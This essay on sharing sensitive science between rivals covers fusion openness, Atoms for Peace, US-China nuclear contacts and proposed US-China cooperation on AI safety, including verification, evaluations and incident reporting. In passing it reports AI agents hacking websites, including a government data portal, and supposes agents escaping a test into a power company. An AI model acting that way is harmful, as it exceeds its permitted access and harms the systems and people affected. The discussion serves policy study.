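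Britain and the United States lifted all secrecy on controlled fusion at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. American scientists submitted 65 fusion papers, Soviet scientists 14 and British scientists nine, according to the IAEA (2008). The three countries found that they had taken similar approaches and met similar problems. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet research, thought ending the secrecy mattered more than any of the results, because none had brought a reactor much nearer.

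Openness nearly led the Soviet programme to abandon its best idea. The American stellarator, which holds plasma in place with specially shaped magnetic fields, attracted the most attention at the Geneva conference. Kurchatov was so impressed that he urged his colleagues to build one instead of T-3, a planned Soviet machine, and two theorists had to argue for keeping T-3. If they had failed, both countries would have spent the next decade on a design that performed worse at the time.

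T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that combines a strong magnetic field with an electric current through the plasma. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Artsimovich's team reported that T-3's plasma had reached about 10 million degrees and held its heat for more than 10 thousandths of a second. According to Chuyanov, a Soviet fusion physicist, the Princeton stellarator had never passed 1 million degrees or held heat for more than one thousandth of a second. Many Western physicists did not believe the Soviet figures, so Artsimovich invited a team from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, to measure the temperature themselves.

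The team took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in 1969, as ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* recounts. They fired a laser into the plasma, where electrons scattered some of the light. The electrons' motion changed the colour of the scattered light slightly. Electrons move faster in hotter plasma, so the colours spread more widely. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 bursts of plasma and mostly found temperatures of around 10 million degrees. Their paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported that the results agreed with those of other methods wherever they could be compared directly.

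Princeton converted its stellarator into a tokamak within six months. Meade (2009), in a talk at the Princeton laboratory, said sceptics became advocates overnight. The British measurement was probably not the only cause. Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) appeared in July, months before the *Nature* paper, and reported that a visit by Artsimovich had already prompted proposals from Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT and others.

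The Soviet Union gained recognition it couldn't have won by announcing its own results. The British gained an excellent test of their laser method, and Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange for their team. American laboratories gained the most, because they got a better design. In 1978 a Princeton tokamak reached about eight times T-3's temperature.

The Soviet Union gave up little by issuing the invitation, because its lead had no clear military value and nobody has yet built a fusion power station, though an official who cared only about staying ahead could have called it a mistake. The exchange also had limits. When American physicists arranged a prize for Mikhail Ioffe, who had shown how to stabilise plasma in another type of machine, the Soviet authorities made him refuse it.

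### Historians for engineers

American and Soviet universities began exchanging students and scholars under an agreement their governments signed in January 1958. The governments negotiated the numbers, and each side nominated its own candidates. A committee of American universities ran the American side until the International Research and Exchanges Board took over in 1968.

Roughly equal numbers of Americans and Soviets took part, but most of the Americans studied history, literature or politics and needed libraries and archives, while most of the Soviets were scientists or engineers who wanted to work in laboratories. The Soviets were also often older and further into their careers. An American historian might come home from a year in Leningrad understanding Soviet society much better, but that didn't offset what a Soviet engineer learned about semiconductors.

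In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the economist Carl Kaysen reviewed a separate exchange programme between the American and Soviet science academies. The panel favoured continuing the exchanges, though Soviet scientists had more to learn in most fields because American science was generally stronger. The Americans gained most in fields where Soviet science was strong, such as mathematics and plasma physics.

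Some effects of the exchanges were political. Two of the first Soviet students at Columbia University were Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, and Alexander Yakovlev, who later helped Mikhail Gorbachev open up Soviet public life. Kalugin came to believe that the exchanges had helped undermine the Soviet system. His view is compatible with the Corson panel's finding that Moscow used some visitors as spies.

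In 1976 a Defense Department task force, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments, studied which kinds of technology transfer helped a rival most in industries such as aircraft, jet engines and semiconductors. It concluded that the government should worry most about design and manufacturing know-how, and less about finished products. It considered transfers most effective when the seller taught the buyer, as when a company builds a complete factory abroad, trains the staff and keeps helping them. It gave a much lower ranking to trade exhibitions, sales brochures and selling a product without explaining how to make it.

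If an American company sold a Soviet ministry 10,000 computer chips, Soviet engineers could use them and take some apart, but they would still have to work out how to make them reliably. If the company instead built the ministry a factory and trained its engineers for two years, they could make chips indefinitely and perhaps improve them. Bucy's group also advised officials not to rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use when deciding whether to release such know-how.

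Congress adopted this approach in 1979 and told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies. The list ran to hundreds of pages, which made it hard to tell what mattered most. The task force was also writing about industry, where a company usually knows what it is selling. It is much harder to say what a visiting physicist learns from a year of conversations and experiments.

### Atoms for Peace

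President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953. He thought nuclear technology would spread anyway and that sharing it under rules was safer than letting it spread without them. The United States, the Soviet Union and others then helped many countries with training, research reactors and power stations. Most recipients were not rivals of the countries helping them, but the programme is the largest test of whether governments can share a technology's civilian uses without sharing its military ones.

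In a 2009 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, allowing for differences in wealth, industry, alliances and military disputes. Countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. He found the link even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists.

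India is the usual example of peaceful nuclear aid contributing to a nuclear test. Canada supplied a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and American laboratories trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. India used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion.

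The main objection is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil nuclear help. The wish for a bomb would then explain both the agreements and the weapons programme, and refusing help might only delay the programme. Fuhrmann tried to account for this statistically and still found a link between that help and weapons programmes, but statistics can't fully measure what governments secretly intend. Very few countries have started weapons programmes, so a handful of cases can also change the results substantially.

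Others question whether ordinary civil nuclear help spreads weapons. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, puts more weight on "sensitive" help, such as bomb designs or plants that produce bomb material. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that a power programme makes secret work easier to detect and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Miller looked at power programmes, so both could be right. Training may make a country able to build a bomb even though its dependence on foreign fuel and reactors gives it a reason not to.

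A country that receives scientific help can also change sides, as the Soviet Union learned with China. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the Soviets helped China with civil and military nuclear work in the 1950s, and that Khrushchev promised to support a Chinese bomb. The two countries then fell out, Soviet help stopped, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hecker thinks the break benefited China's programme by forcing its scientists to rely on themselves.

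### The agreement of 1979

Deng Xiaoping and President Carter signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, the month their countries established full diplomatic relations. Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and Deng wanted American science to help modernise China. The agreement was only a framework, under which government departments then made their own arrangements for physics, agriculture, health, energy and other fields.

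At first, scientific knowledge flowed mostly from the United States to China. American physicists helped China design its first large particle accelerator, and in 1981 American regulators began helping it build up a nuclear safety authority. But China could offer things the United States lacked. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China and found that folic acid pills greatly reduced serious birth defects of the brain and spine. China's large population made the study possible, and people in both countries could use the result.

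The scientific balance between China and the United States shifted at different times in different fields. By the National Science Foundation's count, China first published more science and engineering papers than the United States in 2016. In nuclear power, according to Yanliang Pan in the *Foreign Service Journal*, the American company Westinghouse struggled to sell its new AP1000 reactor until China bought it. Washington endorsed the deal in 2006. China got the technology, and American builders in Georgia learned from the Chinese projects. China now operates more AP1000s than the United States. In 2014 a Chinese institute offered its experimental fast reactor for joint tests with the American Energy Department.

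Pan, who has written about this history with Hecker and also favours cooperation, acknowledges its problems. American prosecutors alleged that Chinese hackers had broken into Westinghouse's systems while the company was negotiating a legal sale of its technology. In 2016 they charged a Chinese state nuclear company with illegally obtaining American know-how. Officials also feared that China would use civilian reactor technology in submarines, and in 2018 Washington heavily restricted nuclear exports to China. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's company, to build its first reactor there.

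In the 1990s Washington pressed Beijing to control exports of nuclear and other sensitive goods, and American experts advised on the regulations. China has since used that system to threaten to restrict rare earth sales to the United States, which nobody seems to have planned for.

The two governments usually renewed the 1979 agreement every five years. When it came up for renewal in 2023, critics in Congress argued that it helped China's armed forces, and officials extended it only for six months at a time. It lapsed in August 2024. In December the governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. They also added terms on sharing data and on the safety of visiting researchers. The United States narrowed the agreement when Chinese science had more to offer than at any earlier renewal. That makes sense if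 a Chinese advance is more dangerous now than it was in 1979, but Americans also give up more by cooperating less.

### Weapons scientists meet

Some of the Chinese physicists who visited in the early years knew a great deal about nuclear bombs. At a Washington dinner in January 1979, Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Wang Ganchang that his interest was "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

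In 1982 Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which his former colleagues analysed. A second American group visited in 1990, and three of its five members had ties to intelligence analysis.

The rocks were useful because foreign governments estimate the size of an underground explosion from the earthquake waves it causes. A common formula is

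m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude, Y is the explosive yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the site. With widely used values for the American test site in Nevada (3.92 and 0.81), a magnitude of 5.5 means about 89 kilotons. With those for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan (4.45 and 0.75), it means about 25. Pan writes that what the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the Chinese tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

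China gained mainly from its scientists' long stays at foreign laboratories. In 1981 a Chinese vice premier asked Louis Rosen, who ran a large physics accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up. Rosen advised sending hundreds of its brightest young scientists abroad for at least a year each, and Chinese physicists were soon working at his accelerator. It was a basic research centre outside the classified areas and had about 1,000 outside users a year. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thinks the Chinese cared more about "how" Americans organised research than about "what" was in a particular weapon. They learned, for instance, to tie experiments closely to computer models. Such knowledge stays useful longer than facts about any one weapon, as the case of Qian Xuesen showed.

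That is very close to the know-how Bucy's task force most wanted to protect. Hecker uses the point to show that China didn't build its modern arsenal simply by stealing, but a critic could cite it as an argument against the visits. Hecker's best reply is that much of this learning also took place at ordinary universities, and that visitors could not take home the results of American nuclear tests. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests, and China stopped in 1996 after 45 or 46. Hecker considers the lack of test data the greatest limit on Chinese warheads today.

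In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of Chinese nuclear weapons research. Their hosts were candid, and the facilities were primitive. That week, without telling him, China tested a device at Lop Nur that helped it develop more advanced warheads.

Hecker hoped for a broad programme with China like the one American laboratories had with Russian ones, but Washington limited it mainly to arms control and the protection of nuclear materials. American and Chinese specialists held workshops, and in June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

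The programme ended with the Cox report of 1999, written by a House committee first set up to investigate the satellite companies described earlier. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. The laboratories came under suspicion, and prosecutors charged a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, with mishandling secrets, but not with spying. The Chinese government then cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and American officials strongly discouraged such contact.

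A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it advised against abandoning scientific contacts. Hecker points out that nobody has proved the leak came from Los Alamos. He has an obvious interest in defending the laboratory he ran, but the panel had less reason to protect it and reached a similar view of the contacts.

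Attempts to restart the programme failed because a Chinese general wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, and the Bush administration could agree only on "legal". The Cox report had also hurt Chinese weapons scientists, because many people in China believed its accusations and thought less of the scientists' achievements.

Hecker thinks that when contact ended, the United States lost one of its few sources of information on the Chinese weapons complex, a way to improve security there, and early talks on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. Those talks might have led to arms control, but that is a guess, and informal meetings that continued for decades produced no lasting change in policy. Ending contact also didn't isolate the Chinese scientists, who had worked with Russian weapons laboratories since 1992. In 2020 the head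 of China's weapons academy sent medical supplies to his Russian partners with a letter about their continuing cooperation.

### What an inspector can check

Exchanges were more reliably useful when each side had something the other needed. Fusion scientists could trade results because they were at similar levels. American and Chinese weapons scientists weren't, but the Americans got to see places that no satellite could show them properly. The number of visitors is a poor measure of the balance, as the exchange of historians for engineers showed. A better measure is what each side can do or find out afterwards that it couldn't before.

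How close the science was to weapons also mattered, but a civilian label is a poor measure of that. Fusion research began as a way to make bomb material and became safe to share because the reactors didn't work and nobody expected them to soon. India's research reactor was civilian, but it produced plutonium from its first years of operation. A better measure is how much work it would take to turn what a country shares into a weapon. An AI model that can already find flaws in software may need very little.

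Site visits helped when visitors had a specific question they could answer by measurement. The British team could check T-3's temperature without trusting anyone in Moscow, and inspectors at the Indian reactor could have counted its fuel. Hecker's team in Mianyang had no such question, and a friendly tour could not reveal a test being prepared in another province.

Know-how is the hardest thing to inspect, because once an engineer has learned to run a better laboratory, no inspector can check whether she uses that skill to make power stations or warheads. Bucy's group was right that a promise of civilian use gives little assurance about know-how, so a government has to weigh the risk before sharing it. The government can share measurements or equipment more freely if its own people can go back and see how the other side uses them.

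## Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

An AI accident in one country can do damage in another. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. Americans would suffer if a Chinese company's agents got into an American power station, or if criminals stole a Chinese model that was good at hacking and used it against American hospitals. The United States may therefore gain by making Chinese AI safer, even while it tries to stay ahead.

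American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The United States had the best safeguards against accidental or unauthorised explosions. It offered them to some countries and refused them to others, even though such an explosion anywhere could have started a war.

### Locks for other countries' weapons

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, tried to explain the difference by comparing four cases.

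| Period | Other country | Safety technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | Soviet Union | simple | shared it |
| 1990–1999 | China | complex | withheld it |
| 1998–2003 | Pakistan | complex | withheld it |
| 1994–2007 | Russia | complex | shared it |

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces, and officials worried that a soldier might use one without permission. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in 1962. The first were little more than combination locks.

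That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Americans hoped the Soviet Union would fit similar locks to its own weapons. Explaining the idea gave away very little, because an engineer can say that a weapon should need a code without revealing how it explodes. It is harder to show how much Soviet engineers relied on what they heard.

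Later safety features were part of the weapon itself. Under American rules, if a warhead's explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a plane crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. An American designer helping a foreign laboratory meet that standard would need to know the shape of the foreign warhead, and the advice might reveal what had worked in American ones. Newer locks were also harder to explain, because engineers built them deep into the weapon's electronics so that a thief couldn't bypass them. The country receiving the help also worried that a lock designed by a foreign power might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

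Ding argues that scientists can share complex safety technology only if they trust one another to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets, and that they build this trust by working together. American and Russian weapons scientists built trust this way after the Cold War, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. The United States had newer and more limited contacts with Chinese weapons scientists, including those Hecker arranged, and did not share the complex technology with China.

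The Soviet case is the best evidence that the technology itself matters, because Washington and Moscow had just come close to nuclear war. The difference between Russia and China is harder to interpret. In the 1990s Russia was poor and fairly friendly to Washington, while American relations with China had soured after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Better relations with Russia may have led to both the laboratory contacts and the decision to share. If so, the scientists' trust mattered less than Ding thinks.

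RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the locks to advise Washington about AI. It recommends that experts start meeting now, because a record of contact makes later cooperation easier. It also suggests that they may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters, so that American help doesn't advance Chinese AI. If Ding is right, these recommendations conflict, since experts who never do technical work together won't build the trust that complex transfers require. They could begin with technical work that reveals little sensitive information.

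### What joint safety research could give away

Bostrom approved of openness about safety techniques as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine how much else it might reveal. They list four risks:

1. The research makes AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
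2. It helps the rival's AI more than the leader's.
3. It exposes secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in the power grid.
4. It gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

People who fear that China will overtake the United States should worry most about research that helps Chinese laboratories more than American ones, while those who fear that China will reach some dangerous ability should worry most about research that makes AI more capable everywhere.

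Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four areas of research. The table gives an example of each area and one of the main dangers they discuss.

| Area | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | proving how much computing power a developer used | inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | a government steers the standard to favour its own companies |
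| Infrastructure | shared computers for safety research | a rival uses them to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | testing whether a model can hack | the tests teach a rival how to get more out of its models |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" argues that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. It doesn't advise against cooperating on the last two, since parts of both are harmless.

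Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. Suppose the two governments agreed to tell each other about any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company reports that it trained a model for 90 days on 5,000 H100 chips and stayed below the limit. Each chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run can't have used more than

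5,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 operations

Even with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, the total would stay under 10^26. To check the claim, an inspector needs to count the chips and confirm the dates. She learns nothing about the training method, and the check doesn't improve anyone's model.

The company could still have done more training in a building the inspector never saw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. They also warn that inspectors could notice how a data centre protects itself, and that a rival who helps design a checking system could leave a hidden way to cheat it. To guard against cheating, they suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

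One proposed model for limiting what inspectors learn is the Open Skies Treaty. Its members let one another fly unarmed planes over their territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution, and the host country could inspect the plane first. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on verification in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This was meant to help both countries trust the methods for checking compliance with a 150-kiloton limit on tests.

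Evaluations are riskier to share because testers look for ways to get the most out of a model, and anyone can use the same methods. In 2022, researchers in Tokyo and at Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and a model's score on one set rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. A tester who found a similar trick for hacking tasks would have improved every model that could use it. A good hacking test also gives developers who want a model that can hack a score to aim for, and a realistic test might describe the systems it is meant to protect. Tests for biased or false answers carry much less risk. Developers can also run some tests in secure environments without seeing the questions.

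The researchers who made this ranking all work at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. An inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre could find smuggled ones, so Beijing might prefer to compare tests, which Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share safely.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights without revealing the weights or their own security measures. These standards would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous Chinese model. They would also make it harder for American spies, so intelligence agencies might object. The standards would not help with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights.

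### Safety methods that make models more useful

The main objection to sharing safety methods is that many of them also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to stop models from giving harmful answers. But it also helped make ChatGPT possible, and OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from a model with 175 billion parameters that wasn't.

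Safer models are also easier to sell and to use. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. If American researchers taught Chinese companies how to stop agents from making costly mistakes, Chinese factories and offices might adopt agents faster, as Chinese policymakers want. The Chinese armed forces could benefit as well, because generals are more likely to deploy systems they trust.

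The size of the gain matters here. Suppose a safety method would cut the chance of a serious Chinese AI accident next year from 2 percent to 1 percent, that Americans would suffer half the damage, and that the method would also save Chinese laboratories 5 percent of their computing power. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that saving is worth about a week of progress. The expected benefit to Americans is

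0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

of the total damage. If the accident would cost $200 billion, sharing the method is worth $1 billion to Americans, and withholding it makes sense only if they value a week of their lead at more than that. All these numbers are invented, and a method that saved a third of computing power would be a different matter. But the example shows why a small gain in capability isn't enough to settle the question.

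Chinese companies also have a strong commercial reason to independently develop any safety method that makes a product better, so withholding such a method would gain the United States little time. They have the least reason to develop methods that make a model safer without making it more attractive to customers, and American help would make the most difference with those methods.

Some of those methods deliberately remove abilities. A developer can filter material about weapons out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a released model. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Americans would benefit directly if Chinese developers filtered their data well. The list of what to filter would need protection, because an attacker could learn from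 it what to look for.

Chinese models' weaker safeguards may not be due to a lack of knowledge. Chinese developers can read the published research, yet American government tests found their models easier to jailbreak than American ones. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If Chinese laboratories neglect safeguards because they are short of time, chips or money, sending them more methods won't change much. Washington could learn more by asking them what they lack.

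### What experts already share

American and Chinese researchers still work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the leading foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors. This is compatible with Gallo and colleagues' finding that there is less joint work than would be expected by chance.

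Britain led the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the United Nations. Bucknall and colleagues treat the report as a form of protocol because experts assess existing research together, but warn that governments might try to influence its conclusions. The experts reveal few secrets by working on it.

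The Singapore Consensus complements that report by proposing what scientists should study next. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea and a research academy under a Chinese ministry also took part. The contributors' listed affiliations include no American government body.

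The participants agreed on priorities for addressing hacking, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents, open-weight models and loss of control of AI. For example, they want laboratories to report serious AI-enabled hacking incidents to one another, and companies worldwide to check orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

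Bengio and colleagues, citing Bucknall and colleagues, say that each side could share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The claim seems too broad. Bengio's group excludes sensitive intellectual property, but its priorities include harder tests of AI's hacking ability and studies of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests in areas like these among the riskiest things for rivals to share. The Americans and Chinese in Singapore could safely agree that such tests are needed, and each country could then write its own.

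Other experts meet privately in unofficial talks, known as Track II, which can continue when governments stop speaking. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Western and Chinese scientists together, and their meeting in Venice recommended work on verification. In July 2026 American and Chinese nuclear security specialists met at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years before. NTI (2026), the American organisation that co-hosted the meeting, says that strategic competition has derailed the official work on nuclear security. The experts have kept in touch, and according to Ding, that contact would make it easier to share complex technology if politics improved.

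### What the governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi went further, establishing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments set the next exchange for November.

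In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted each country to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Officials would also exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. By Bucknall and colleagues' ranking, exchanging testing practice is riskier than reporting incidents, but it need not be. Officials could compare which dangers they test for and how long they allow for testing before a release, without sharing test questions or techniques.

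The channel resembles the early nuclear locks, since a government can explain and use it without revealing how its models work. It could also prevent a serious misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

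But the governments haven't said what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted there, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the calls. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A warning also helps only if the other side believes it. If Beijing said that AI agents inside an American power company had escaped from a test, Washington would want to see records of what they had done, which might reveal how the agents worked. The channel might therefore depend on the kind of verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

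Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, and the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that he gave no details of what they would be or when officials would negotiate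 them.

Competition continued throughout, and the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. Safer Chinese models would be another defence, and the United States could pursue both. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

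Chan, of Brookings, suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve these talks. If so, the lead helps safety in a way the race models leave out, but exaggerated reports of China catching up could endanger the talks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
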